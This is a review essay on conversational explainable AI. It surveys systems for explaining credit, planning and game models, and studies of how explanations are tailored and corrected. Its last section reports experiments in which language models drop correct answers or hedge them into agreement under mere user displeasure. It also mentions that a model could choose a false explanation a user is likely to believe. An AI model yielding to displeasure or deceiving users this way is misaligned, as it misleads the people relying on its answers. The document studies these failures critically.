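Suppose a bank uses SimXAI to explain its credit model, which has rejected a £10,000 loan application from a woman who earns £30,000. She asks what would happen if she borrowed £8,000 instead, and SimXAI answers that the model would still reject her application. She asks about an income of £40,000 and gets the same answer. Then she types, "And if it were higher?"

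The language model should call a function, since the answer depends on the credit model. The obvious choice is the function for changed inputs, which takes a whole application, so the language model has to fill in every value. "It" probably means her income, which she has just mentioned, although it could grammatically mean the loan amount. "Higher" must mean above £40,000, because she already has the answer for that figure. A system that took "higher" to mean above her actual income might test £35,000, which would not help her.

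The loan amount is harder to settle, because she may want to keep the reduction to £8,000 or may have abandoned it when she moved on to her income. She also hasn't stated her new income anywhere in the dialogue. SimXAI should therefore reach step 5 and ask which income and loan amount she has in mind. The danger is that the language model makes up a figure, perhaps £50,000, and runs the function as if she had supplied it.

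The applicant may not have a figure in mind. If she wants to know how much she would have to earn, the function that searches for changes that would lead to approval is more useful than a series of guesses. However, SimXAI's description of that function includes no argument for varying income alone, so the search might recommend changing something else. Glass-Box's "Why given?" question lets the listener choose the feature. However SimXAI interprets the question, its answer should state the income and loan amount it used so that the applicant can correct a misreading.

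### What SimXAI's scores measure

Nguyen and colleagues tested how often SimXAI chose the right function:

| Test | Questions | Correct function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short dialogues | 26 | 88% |
| Long dialogues about sentiment analysis | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long dialogues about heart-rate prediction | 31 | 96% |

They suggest that the extra context helps SimXAI identify what users want. The dialogue tests are too small to establish this, since one question in the short dialogues changes the score by almost four percentage points. The long dialogues may also be easier because GPT-5.1 wrote them, in some cases with the function descriptions in its prompt, so their questions may fit the functions better than real users' questions would. Five members of the research group rated the realism of these dialogues at 3.75 out of 5 on average.

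The scores in the table also measure only whether SimXAI chose the right function. It would still score a point if it chose the changed-input function for "What if it was 105?" but then altered BMI instead of glucose. In a separate test of context-dependent questions, 90.9% of the sentiment answers and 94.7% of the heart-rate answers used the dialogue coherently.

For step 7, the researchers found that SimXAI's wording was true to the function's output in 93.6% of the sentiment answers and 91.5% of the heart-rate answers. The remaining errors are a drawback of replacing templates, which are less likely to introduce claims that the output does not support.

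An answer can match the function's output and still misdescribe the model. If the attribution method identifies the wrong input as important, SimXAI can report that result accurately and get a perfect score. Follow-up questions might not expose the error, because the same faulty method could supply those answers too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover this. They also criticise a proposal to have the language model in ECHO, a similar system from 2025, try again until the answer is satisfactory, since a merely plausible answer could satisfy the user.

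Nguyen and colleagues also had 30 members of the public use both the original TalkToModel and a version with SimXAI as its conversational layer, with the same diabetes model and explanation methods in both. For each version, participants completed three tasks containing nine multiple-choice questions in total, some of which required follow-ups. They answered 92.1% correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. These figures exclude questions that participants marked as unanswerable; counting those as wrong gives 84.1% and 53.3%. Participants also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with SimXAI, and 24 of the 30 preferred it.

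This is good evidence that SimXAI makes information easier to get. It is weaker evidence that people understood the model better, because many questions involved looking something up, such as a patient's glucose level or the most important feature. The original system also used an older, smaller language model to interpret questions, so the study cannot separate the benefit of SimXAI's design from that of a better language model.

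### Questions about a plan

The same division of labour works when the listener wants an explanation of a plan. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use language models to translate between the user and an automated planner, because they do not trust language models to do complex planning reliably. In their simplest example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but does not have time for both the dinner and the match.

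The system bases its explanations on two kinds of sets. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that the planner cannot achieve together, but could if the user dropped any one of them. Dinner and the match form such a group. A minimal correction set contains the goals the user must drop to make the rest achievable, with none dropped unnecessarily. Here it contains either dinner or the match. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, the system replies that she would need to cancel the match.

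One language model classifies each question and identifies the goals it refers to. If a user asks "Why can I not visit Alice?" and then "Can you enforce it?", the model must recognise that "it" means the visit. The system then decides whether the question needs a new calculation. If the user only wants a summary of the last explanation, the question goes straight to the language model that writes the answers. That model receives both the conflicts and the possible corrections from the start, because people who ask why a goal is impossible often then ask how to achieve it.

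Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found that the system had correctly identified both the type of question and its subject in 91. In most of the errors, the system either asked for clarification it didn't need or treated a question that needed a new calculation as a request for rewording.

In a study by Fouilhé and colleagues, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 possible goals, each worth points. Those who could ask questions in their own words scored an average of 20.8 out of a possible 27. Those who chose from a fixed list of questions and received template answers scored 20.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. The first group did find the explanations more helpful. The system had suggested 61.7% of the questions they asked. It offered suggestions because people in a pilot study had struggled to think of questions.

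### When an explanation becomes an argument, and when it ends

Some researchers specify in advance which moves each party may make in an explanatory dialogue. The philosopher Douglas Walton divided such a dialogue into opening, argumentation and closing stages, and added an "examination" to check whether the explanation had succeeded. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) objected that such models were idealised and lacked supporting data. They based their own model on 398 explanation dialogues from sources including journalists' interviews, chatbot logs and Supreme Court transcripts.

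In one model of explanation dialogue, the listener asks a question, and the explainer either answers or asks for clarification. The listener can then accept the explanation, ask for more, or dispute a claim, which starts an argument. For example, a loan applicant who is told that her income is too low is still seeking an explanation if she asks whether bonuses count, but she starts an argument if she objects that the bank approved her brother, who earns less. The explanation resumes when the argument ends, and a single explanation can contain several arguments.

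An explanation can end when the listener accepts it, but it can also end with a statement from the explainer. An argument can end with a counterargument that nobody answers. The end of a dialogue is therefore poor evidence that the listener understood. Walton's examination was meant to test that understanding.

Madumal and colleagues used a framework that also allows for commitment rules, which define what each party is bound to by what it says. They specified no such rules because they could not observe commitments in their transcripts. As a result, their model controls the order of moves but does not stop an explainer from contradicting itself.

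Wijekoon and colleagues extended this model with a separate type of dialogue for their three kinds of follow-up. In the resulting Explanation Experience Dialogue Model, a follow-up has the same purpose as the original question. For example, an applicant who asks for more detail about a refusal is following up, but one who asks what she should change has a new purpose and starts a new explanation.

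In one study, 54 people used one of two versions of a loan chatbot. Those who could ask follow-up questions rated it more positively and spent longer with it, about 18 minutes on average versus 13. However, their version also added a written commentary to every explanation, and people in the other group complained that they lacked one. The higher ratings may therefore be due more to the commentary than to the follow-up questions.

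Stepin, Budzynska and colleagues (2024), in *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, designed stricter dialogue rules for classifiers that use explicit rules to make decisions. In their example, the system classifies a beer as Blanche because its colour is pale and its bitterness is low. The user may ask what bitterness means, which numerical range counts as low, or why the beer is not a stout. The system keeps lists of the remaining questions and crosses each one off after answering it. A new explanation resets the lists of terms the user can ask about. The user can also ask for an alternative explanation, and the dialogue ends when the user accepts or rejects the classification.

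In the 60 dialogues that Stepin and colleagues collected, users asked for an alternative to nearly half of the 76 counterfactuals they received, so the explanation the system ranked first was evidently often not the one they wanted. Almost all users accepted the classification in the end, but the researchers used only correct classifications, so the study cannot show whether the dialogue would help people notice a wrong one.

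Some users also found the rules restrictive. One wanted a way to return to earlier points in the conversation. Another had moved on from Blanche to India pale ale and then asked about bitterness. The system gave the range for high bitterness, the term in its latest explanation. The user wanted the range for low bitterness, which the system had on record, but its rules allowed questions only about the current explanation.

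## Choosing what to say to this listener, and how much

Even a system that answers follow-up questions well has to decide how much to say in its first explanation. The right amount depends on what the listener already knows, which the system usually has to guess.

### Starting with as little as possible

In *Explanations in Cooperative Problem Solving Systems*, Mastaglio and Reeves describe watching sales staff help customers in a hardware store that stocked more than 350,000 items. The staff explained as little as they could, then followed up on whatever the customer found unclear. None of them explained things the way a "man page" does, a manual entry that covers everything about a computer command and is often too long to be useful. Mastaglio and Reeves also cite reading research suggesting that extra words make people more likely to forget the essential facts before they reach the end.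 Their account of the store is only a few sentences long and does not measure what customers understood, so it shows how experienced staff explain things but not whether longer explanations would have been less effective.

Lisp-Critic, a program that suggests improvements to Lisp code, offers information in four layers: the name of the rule behind a suggestion, the user's code next to the rewritten version, a short explanation in words, and the machine's full documentation, opened at a relevant place. In many situations the first two layers gave users enough to accept or reject the suggestion. To write the short explanation, Lisp-Critic lists the concepts someone must know to understand the suggestion, removes those the user already knows according to its user model, and selects a few of the rest. An earlier version sorted users into novices, intermediates and experts, with a ready-made explanation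 for each group. That version had limited success, and the developers concluded that they needed a more detailed model of each person.

Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022), in *Mediators*, propose that a system explaining a language-processing model's output should give an "atomic" explanation in each turn, with only a few pieces of information, to prompt the listener to ask for more. In their example, a classifier labels a film review positive because it praises "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". The system could start by saying that "best" and "unpredictable" mattered most. If the listener asks what would change the prediction, it could reply that replacing "best" with "finest" turns the label negative.

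The second answer reveals a serious weakness in the classifier, but the user gets that answer only if she thinks to ask. *Mediators* is a position paper and does not test whether users would think to ask.

### Listeners who do not ask

Many listeners don't find the gaps that a short first explanation leaves. The social robot in Stange and Kopp's *Towards Robots That Meet Users’ Need for Explanation* explained its behaviour when people asked, but participants hesitated to ask even though the researchers had specifically told them to. Participants in Fouilhé and colleagues' pilot study also struggled to think of questions.

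Asking also takes some knowledge, because someone typing to a chatbot has to put the problem into words. A loan applicant who has never heard that lenders distinguish between "hard" and "soft" credit inquiries is unlikely to ask which kind lowered her score. A minimal explanation therefore suits people who know roughly what they are missing and is least useful to complete beginners.

One remedy is to volunteer an explanation when the listener probably needs it. In an online study, Stange and Kopp showed 97 people six videos of a robot doing surprising things, each with an explanation. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was already clearest. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem more desirable. This suggests that a robot should explain itself when it does something both surprising and unwelcome, as people tend to do in that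 situation. However, a good excuse could make a behaviour seem just as desirable as a true explanation would.

### Why models of the listener go wrong

A system could more easily decide how much to say if it knew exactly what the listener knew. Researchers in the 1980s showed that programs could tailor their answers using a model of the user's knowledge, but they generally assumed that a detailed and correct model already existed. Moore and Paris (1992) disputed this assumption in *Exploiting user feedback to compensate for the unreliability of user models*. Writing a model by hand for every user takes far too long and invites mistakes, and Karen Spärck Jones had questioned whether a program could build one automatically. Since nobody can guarantee that a user model is complete or accurate, Moore and Paris argued, a system has to be able to recover when the model is wrong.

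Some of the evidence comes from conversations between people. In one, a student writing a calculator program has to store operators such as plus and minus. The teacher suggests giving each operator a code number: 1 for plus, 2 for minus. The student objects that plus and minus are both 1. He is thinking of their precedence, a different number that determines which operation the calculator performs first. The teacher clears this up, and the student replies "Oh... uh... uh...", so the teacher tries another method.

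Later the student asks whether to store the operator or its precedence. The teacher says the operator. When the student asks "Only?", the teacher explains that the program can work out the precedence from the operator, but not the reverse. Moore and Paris argue that a teacher with a complete model of the student would have included this reason the first time. This teacher managed without such a model because the student kept reacting.

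Moore and Paris cite studies which found that experts quickly assign a person to a stereotype, answer accordingly, and revise the stereotype if the person's reactions don't fit. They wanted systems to do the same, and their planner does so by reconsidering the assumptions stored in its text plan.

The argument is convincing about user models but overstates how much feedback can help, because feedback can correct only the misunderstandings that a listener notices and reveals. The teacher could hear the student hesitate, which a system can't do in a typed conversation. A system that relies on feedback therefore also needs a way to judge whether a listener who raises no questions has understood.

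### How SNAPE chooses its next move

SNAPE, a program from Bielefeld University, explains the board game Quarto. In *SNAPE*, Robrecht and Kopp treat each turn of the explanation as a decision under uncertainty. The program stores the game as small facts, such as "Quarto is a board game", and groups them into blocks on topics such as the board. Its user model, which they call a partner model, estimates how well the listener understands each fact on a scale from 0 to 1. It also estimates her expertise in games, her attentiveness and her willingness to cooperate.

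Within a block, SNAPE uses a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choosing actions when their results are uncertain. The state consists of the facts in the block and the listener's estimated understanding of each. SNAPE can either provide a new fact or deepen one it has already introduced, by repeating it in other words, adding information or giving an example. The block is complete when every estimate exceeds 0.75, which earns a reward of 100. Until then, SNAPE incurs a penalty for each fact still below the threshold, which favors finishing quickly.

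A new fact starts at *e*/*c*, where *e* is the listener's expertise and *c* is the complexity of the fact. If an attempt to deepen the fact succeeds, its level rises from *L* to

*L* + ((1 − *L*)/*c*) × ((*k* + *e*)/2)

The value of *k* is 0.4 for repeating, 0.6 for adding information and 0.9 for giving an example. Moves that can achieve more are also more likely to fail, because the chance of success is the listener's attentiveness multiplied by 0.9 for repeating, 0.6 for adding information and 0.4 for giving an example.

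Suppose a listener has an expertise of 0.5 and an attentiveness of 0.9, and SNAPE has just told her a fact of complexity 1. Her estimated understanding is 0.5, and the formulas give these results:

| Move | Chance of success | Level after one success | Average turns to pass 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 81% | 0.725 | 2.5 |
| Add information | 54% | 0.775 | 1.9 |
| Give an example | 36% | 0.85 | 2.8 |

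Adding information is the best choice for her, because a repetition has to succeed twice and an example fails too often. SNAPE uses Monte Carlo tree search rather than calculating these averages directly. The search simulates many possible continuations and favours the moves that lead to the highest total reward.

The listener can then react positively, negatively or not at all. A positive reaction raises the fact's level to 0.9, and a negative one returns it to its starting value. If she doesn't react, SNAPE uses its prediction of what the move achieved. After each block, it also updates its general model of her. Frequent reactions raise her attentiveness score, and positive reactions to difficult facts raise her expertise score. These changes alter the formulas for the next block, which is why Robrecht and Kopp call the process "non-stationary".

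Two sample dialogues show how SNAPE treats silence. When Hermione, a simulated expert, doesn't react to an explanation of where the unused pieces go, SNAPE repeats it. When she still doesn't react, it moves on as if she had understood. When Harry, a distracted beginner, is silent, it gives him extra information and then an example. This is sensible if SNAPE is right about both listeners, but a beginner it mistakes for an expert would get the least help when she is lost and says nothing.

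Robrecht and Kopp tested whether SNAPE could correct such a mistake. They started it with right and wrong assumptions about simulated listeners, and in each case its estimates had largely adjusted to the feedback within about four blocks. This shows that the partner model adapts to feedback, but the test could not show whether the explanations help anyone understand Quarto, because the simulated listeners reacted with fixed probabilities and could not learn.

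### Testing SNAPE on people

*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) presents a successor, SNAPE-PM, and tests it on human listeners. SNAPE-PM adds a fourth trait, cognitive load, which is how much of the listener's working memory the explanation uses. It estimates the probability that each trait is low, medium or high, and a dynamic Bayesian network updates these probabilities from the previous estimates and the latest evidence. Frequent feedback suggests the listener is attentive, and typed questions suggest she is cooperative. If she types more slowly or deletes more than usual, SNAPE-PM infers that her cognitive load has risen.

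Her knowledge mainly determines what SNAPE-PM says next, and the four traits determine how it says it. For example, it can state directly that each player chooses the piece their opponent must place, or it can contrast this rule with chess. The comparison suits an experienced player but may confuse someone who doesn't know chess. SNAPE-PM combines several facts in one message only if the listener seems able to take them all in. It prefers to introduce a fact when she already understands the facts it depends on, and when it returns to a fact to explain it further, it chooses one close to the fact it has just mentioned. If she seems inattentive or uncooperative, it is less ready to assume from her silence that a message got through.

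The researchers randomly assigned 199 people to one of three versions. The baseline stated each fact once and accepted no feedback. The second version adapted only to what the listener seemed to know, and the third also adapted to the four traits. The paper reports that adapted explanations led to better understanding and that the broader partner model had positive effects. The comparison with the baseline provides little evidence about adaptation itself, because the baseline group could not ask questions or hear a fact twice. The comparison between the two adaptive versions is fairer, since people could ask questions in both.

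An earlier online study of the simpler SNAPE compared adapting in advance with adapting during the conversation. Both improved general understanding, but only adapting during the conversation produced significantly deeper understanding. All these results concern a single board game, whose rules the researchers could list completely. A system that explains tax law or a medical diagnosis would need to map far more facts and prerequisites.

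### Explanations that both parties build

The work on SNAPE-PM treats an explanation as "co-constructed", meaning that the explainer and the listener build it together. The explainer monitors the listener's understanding and adjusts the support as she progresses, and the listener influences the explanation by reacting, asking questions and trying to put the idea in her own words. SNAPE-PM lets the listener change the order, wording and depth of the explanation, but its designers decided beforehand which facts she has to understand, so the explanation is only partly co-constructed.

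Language models can hold open-ended conversations, but they do not necessarily keep track of what the listener has understood. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues tested this in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025). People discussed a topic with a language model, and in one version of the study the model was instructed to explain co-constructively. The models did some of what good human explainers do, such as asking questions to check understanding, and this could increase engagement and improve understanding. They were less able to monitor what the person currently understood and adjust the explanation to it.

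In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Been Kim and colleagues propose that a language model should explain itself in conversation, building up a picture of the user and using it to help her form a better picture of the model. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal workings. They hope that models could teach people concepts that no human has yet formed.

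Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may sacrifice completeness for interactivity, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes safety work if the model might be deceptive. A model can use information about what confuses a user to choose a helpful example or a false explanation that she is likely to believe. The method is also hard to evaluate because each user's responses change the model's next output, so researchers cannot easily separate the quality of the explanation from the user's contribution.

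### Answering questions the listener has not asked

The philosopher Peter Achinstein held that a person explains something by answering a question with the intention of making the matter understandable to the listener, so giving a correct answer is not enough. Philosophers call this an illocutionary act, an act that someone performs by saying something, such as making a promise. Whether an answer succeeds depends on the listener, since an expert may need only a few words and a beginner may need everything spelled out.

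Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering*, try to implement this view in software. They first address an apparent counterexample, the introductory lecture, in which a professor explains something to students who haven't asked a question and may not know enough to ask one. They reply that a good lecture answers questions the students would want answered, such as what the thing is, why it matters and how it works. They call these questions "archetypal" and redefine illocution, for the purposes of a computer program, as deliberately answering them.

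This definition is easier to program than Achinstein's, but it leaves out much of what he meant. A program can answer a fixed list of questions without trying to make a particular person understand. Sovrano and Vitali themselves report that Achinstein denied that filling in a ready-made template counts as explaining, and answering the same list for every user comes close to filling in a template.

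Their program, YAI4Hu, extracts concepts and the relations between them from a collection of documents about the system it explains. For each concept, it scores how well each passage answers questions such as "what?", "why?" and "how?". It discards the weak matches, files each remaining passage under one question to avoid repetition, and summarises the results. A user who clicks on "hard inquiry" in an explanation of a refused loan sees an overview of the term, where she can click on further terms. She can also type her own question.

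Sovrano and Vitali tested YAI4Hu on students, using a credit-approval system and a program that predicts heart disease. One group used YAI4Hu. A second used a reduced version that answered only "how" and "why" questions and did not let users type their own. A third received a static page with links to the full source material, more than 50 printed pages for each system. The credit test had 68 respondents and the heart test had 55, and each respondent took a quiz of 7 or 18 questions.

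People with YAI4Hu scored higher than those with the static page in both the credit test (p = 0.009, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 1 in 100 such experiments) and the heart test (p = 0.032). The reduced version did better than the static page in the credit test, though with borderline significance (p = 0.050), and showed no clear advantage in the heart test. YAI4Hu users were not significantly more satisfied in either test, and there was no clear difference in how long people took.

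The researchers made several comparisons, so at least one was fairly likely to look significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, only the credit result for YAI4Hu remained significant among the overall scores. Even that result calls for caution, because the main analysis covered only people with a middling score on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered no quiz questions correctly, reasoning that they had not paid attention. In each test, this rule excluded three people, all of whom had used YAI4Hu, so it removed the lowest possible scores from that group alone.

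The study also doesn't show whether answering questions that users haven't asked is helpful. YAI4Hu answers more archetypal questions than the reduced version and also lets people type their own. Either difference could explain its better results, and Sovrano and Vitali acknowledge that the interface design may also have contributed.

### What developers ask of chat assistants

In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI asked for thorough answers without redundant text. If a request is ambiguous, the assistant should usually attempt it and say what further information would help. It should ask first if a wrong guess would have serious consequences or the request is too unclear to attempt. Attempting an ambiguous request resembles the approach of Moore and Paris, in which the system makes an assumption and relies on the user to correct it.

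The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 puts more emphasis on what the person wants from the exchange. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and consider the user's unstated goals and standards. The document notes that some people who ask for help with code want to learn to program, while others only want the code. These people need different explanations even if they type the same request. Both documents describe what the companies want their models to do, which is not evidence that the models do it.

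Study modes let the user choose how the assistant explains things. When she turns on the study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025, the assistant gives hints, asks guiding questions and checks what she has understood before going on. Interactive diagrams make it easier to ask for an explanation. In Google's Gemini, a student can click on part of a cell diagram to have it explained, without knowing what the part is called.

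The best-known evidence on learning comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment that gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A tutoring version, which gave hints prepared by teachers instead of complete answers, improved practice scores by 127% and largely removed the harm in the exam, though its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised without AI. A complete answer can therefore be too much help for a student who wants to learn, even if it is correct, clear and exactly what she asked for.

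## Correcting an explanation already given

Even a carefully chosen explanation can fail, and the right repair depends on how it failed. Suppose a bank refuses a loan, and its chatbot tells the applicant that her income of £30,000 took 30 points off her score. Four things can go wrong:

- The explanation is too thin. She asks whether her debts counted as well. The chatbot should elaborate, adding that they took off another 12 points. What it said about income still stands.
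- The explanation is unclear. She doesn't understand what the 30 points came off. The chatbot should put it another way: the calculation starts from the average applicant's score, and her income brings hers down by 30 points.
- The explanation is clear, but she infers too much from it. She concludes that a better-paid job would win back the 30 points. The figure describes her present application and doesn't show how the score would respond to a different income. The chatbot should point out this limit, then run the model with a higher income.
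- The explanation is wrong. The chatbot explained last month's version of the model, and in the current version her debts did most of the damage. It should withdraw the claim about income and say what follows. Any advice it based on that claim has lost its support, but the refusal stands, because the mistake was in the explanation and not in the decision.

When the applicant says "But I earn £30,000!", she may be asking for detail, expressing confusion or starting to object, so her words may not show which repair she needs. PEA could respond to "Huh?" by trying another explanation strategy, but that helps only if the original explanation was right and the listener knows that something is missing.

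### When the listener infers too much

In the interviews by Xuan and colleagues, people filled gaps in explanations with their own assumptions. The nine participants studied three explanations of one applicant's score: a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same. After each explanation, participants had to say which inputs mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt, what would happen if it increased, and how the applicant could reach a score of 50. No single explanation could answer all four questions.

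All nine tried to rank the inputs using the ICE curves, for instance by assuming that the input with the steepest curve was the most important. A steep curve shows that the score is sensitive to an input, not how much the input's current value contributed. Seven assumed that the inputs in the counterfactual were the most important, although a counterfactual shows only which changes would be enough to change the outcome. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because they don't show how they were made, which a listener needs to know when going beyond their scope.

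The researchers then showed all three explanations on one screen, which gave participants everything they needed but did not reliably help them. People tended to settle on one explanation and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One participant had decided from an ICE curve that the number of loans had helped the applicant, and took its absence from the counterfactual as further proof. Another could not make sense of the feature attribution and ignored it.

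A chatbot that answered each question with the appropriate explanation did little better. One participant read a feature attribution and still believed that a counterfactual identifies the important inputs. The feature attribution correctly answered a new question but did not contradict the participant's false belief about the earlier explanation. Xuan and colleagues found a parallel in research on "refutation texts", which correct a misconception by naming it, explaining why it is wrong and offering an alternative.

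Their system, Explanation Navigator, applies this idea in four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to learn from the question.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide that, using a knowledge base in which the developers have described each method's purpose, workings and limits.
3. If there is a mismatch, it states the relevant limit and the reason for it.
4. It runs a method that can answer the question and presents the result beside the original explanation.

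If there is no mismatch, the system simply answers the question. It mentions only the limit relevant to the question, because a full list would leave the user to work out which limits matter.

Xuan and colleagues tested the system online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. One group received the explanation with a short note on what it conveys. Another used a version of the system that stopped after stating the limit, and a third used the full Navigator. People in the last two groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without using the system. The explanation gave enough information to answer four of them. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

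| Questions answered correctly | Explanation only | Limit stated | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable, feature attribution | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Every difference between groups on the unanswerable questions was statistically significant. On the answerable questions about ICE curves, Navigator users did 13.4 percentage points better than people with the explanation alone. The full Navigator had no significant advantage over the shorter version on answerable questions, as expected, because the two work identically when the explanation is sufficient.

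Navigator users' scores on the answerable questions rose, which would not have happened if they had merely learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. The paper's overall scores are less reliable. It reports 49.3% for people who saw only a feature attribution, but their scores of 67.6% on four questions and 28.7% on the other six average 44.3%.

No group in the experiment received the missing explanation without a statement of the limit, so the evidence that the explanation alone would fail comes from the nine interviews. The experiment also did not test people's beliefs before they used the system. The results therefore show that Navigator users misread explanations less often, but not that it corrected misreadings they already had. Navigator users still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

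### Withdrawing what was wrong

When an AI system has given a wrong explanation, it needs to correct that explanation as well as answer the next question better, because the listener may still be acting on the first answer. One solution is to adopt the kind of commitment rules that Madumal and colleagues left out of their model. Under these rules, a later answer must either agree with earlier statements or openly retract them. In an open retraction, the system identifies the mistaken claim, gives the reason for dropping it and lists the other statements that must be dropped as a result.

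Few early advisory programs could correct advice they had already given. Pautler and Quilici (1998), in *A Computational Model Of Recognizing and Revising Inappropriate Advice*, observed that existing models generally attributed objections to user error. These programs would present the advice differently or explain why the user was wrong, whereas Pautler and Quilici's adviser could change the advice itself.

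In their example, a user asks for the best way to remove a file on a Unix computer. The "rm" command deletes it, and "rm -i" asks for confirmation first. The user could also move the file to a temporary directory or a floppy disk. The adviser scores each option on its side effects, on properties such as speed and simplicity, and on how much preparation it takes, such as finding a disk.

The adviser scores an option's side effects by multiplying each goal's importance to the user by how well the option serves that goal, then adding the results. It initially assumes a typical user, who gives a weight of 10 to preventing accidental deletion and 8 to being able to recover the file. "rm -i" rates 9 on the first goal and −1 on the second, so it scores 10 × 9 + 8 × (−1) = 82. It loses 28 points for being slower and less simple than "rm".

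The adviser recommends "rm -i". The user replies that she doesn't want to answer questions, a goal to which the adviser had given no weight. It suggests the temporary directory instead. She then says that she wants the file off the machine, and it suggests the floppy disk. Giving each new goal a weight of 10 and simply adding the three kinds of score reproduces this sequence:

| Option | At first | No questions | Off the machine too |
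|---|---|---|---|
| "rm" | −180 | −80 | 20 |
| "rm -i" | **54** | −46 | 54 |
| Temporary directory | 2 | **102** | 2 |
| Floppy disk | −48 | 52 | **152** |

The advice changes because each objection reveals something about what the user wants. If she had typed only "That's no good", the weights and the recommendation would have stayed the same. But the adviser can correct only its assumptions about the user. Its ratings of the commands are the same for everyone, so it could not learn from her that the computer empties its temporary directory every night. It also does not openly retract anything in the sample dialogue, where it presents its second suggestion as "an alternative".

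Objections about facts call for an exchange of arguments. In formal models of argument, claims and objections are arguments that attack one another, and a claim is accepted if it can be defended against every attack. Suppose the applicant says her income can't have counted against her, because her brother earns less and got a loan. The chatbot can defend its claim by answering that he has no debts, so his approval doesn't show that income is irrelevant. If she then points out that the explanation carries the date of the old model, the chatbot has no defence and must withdraw the claim.

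This procedure shows why a claim is accepted or rejected, but the result depends on which arguments the two parties raise. A false claim goes uncorrected if the applicant never notices the date. The system also has to recognise which claim an objection disputes. This is easy with formal rules and much harder in free conversation.

### Do language models yield to displeasure?

An AI system should correct a wrong answer when the user gives a sound reason or evidence, whether politely or furiously, and should keep a right answer when the user is merely displeased. Both behaviors need testing, because a system that never changes its answers would still keep every right one. Displeasure may be a good reason to check an answer again, but any change should be based on what turns up in the check.

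In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, earlier language models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average, as recounted in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026).

Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 more recent models with scripted objections that contained no counter-evidence, such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this". The models kept their claim in 65% of 32,340 replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15% and substituted a different claim in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim least often, in 0.8% of replies, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model most often, in 40%. Size does not explain the difference, since the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B abandoned its claim in only 1.8% of replies.

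A model that rarely abandons its claims can still weaken them under pressure. When users accused GPT-5.2 of giving harmful advice, it kept its original claim intact 24.5 percentage points less often than usual. It almost never dropped a claim, so it must mostly have softened them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held on to its claims more firmly than usual under the same accusation.

About 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were correct, so abandoning a factual claim was usually a mistake. With so few wrong answers, the study provides almost no evidence about how often these models defend them. A language model classified the replies, and it was good at telling kept claims from dropped ones but less consistent in judging how much a claim had been softened.

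The models apologised in a third of replies, but 59% of those apologies came with the original claim unchanged, so a user who reads "I apologise" as a retraction will often be wrong. Apologies became more common as the challenge grew harsher, rising from 22.5% to 42.4%. Conversely, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) argues that when the user holds the false belief, a model may technically correct it but surround the correction with so much agreement and hedging that the user goes on believing it.

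Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured how often four small open models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones on multiple-choice questions when challenged with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The permitted length of the reply made a large difference. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%.

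Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If *a* is the share of right answers, *c* the share of wrong answers it repairs and *k* the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so the longer replies raised its accuracy by 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, or about 5.7 percentage points. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. OLMo-2 7B, another of the models, started at 76.6% on one test and lost an estimated 1.2 points, although that loss was within the margin of error.

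Making a model less likely to change its answers can also make it correct fewer wrong ones. In a test that allowed no reasoning before the answer, Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity so that it never abandoned a right answer, and the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. With longer replies, Lee found no sign that a single internal tendency to switch answers caused both behaviours.

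In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated what the user does, such as asking again or objecting, from any answer the user supplies. On 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after one repeat, asking several more times corrected two answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the correct answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. But supplying a plausible wrong answer also turned many right answers into wrong ones, so the model was following suggestions whether or not they were correct.

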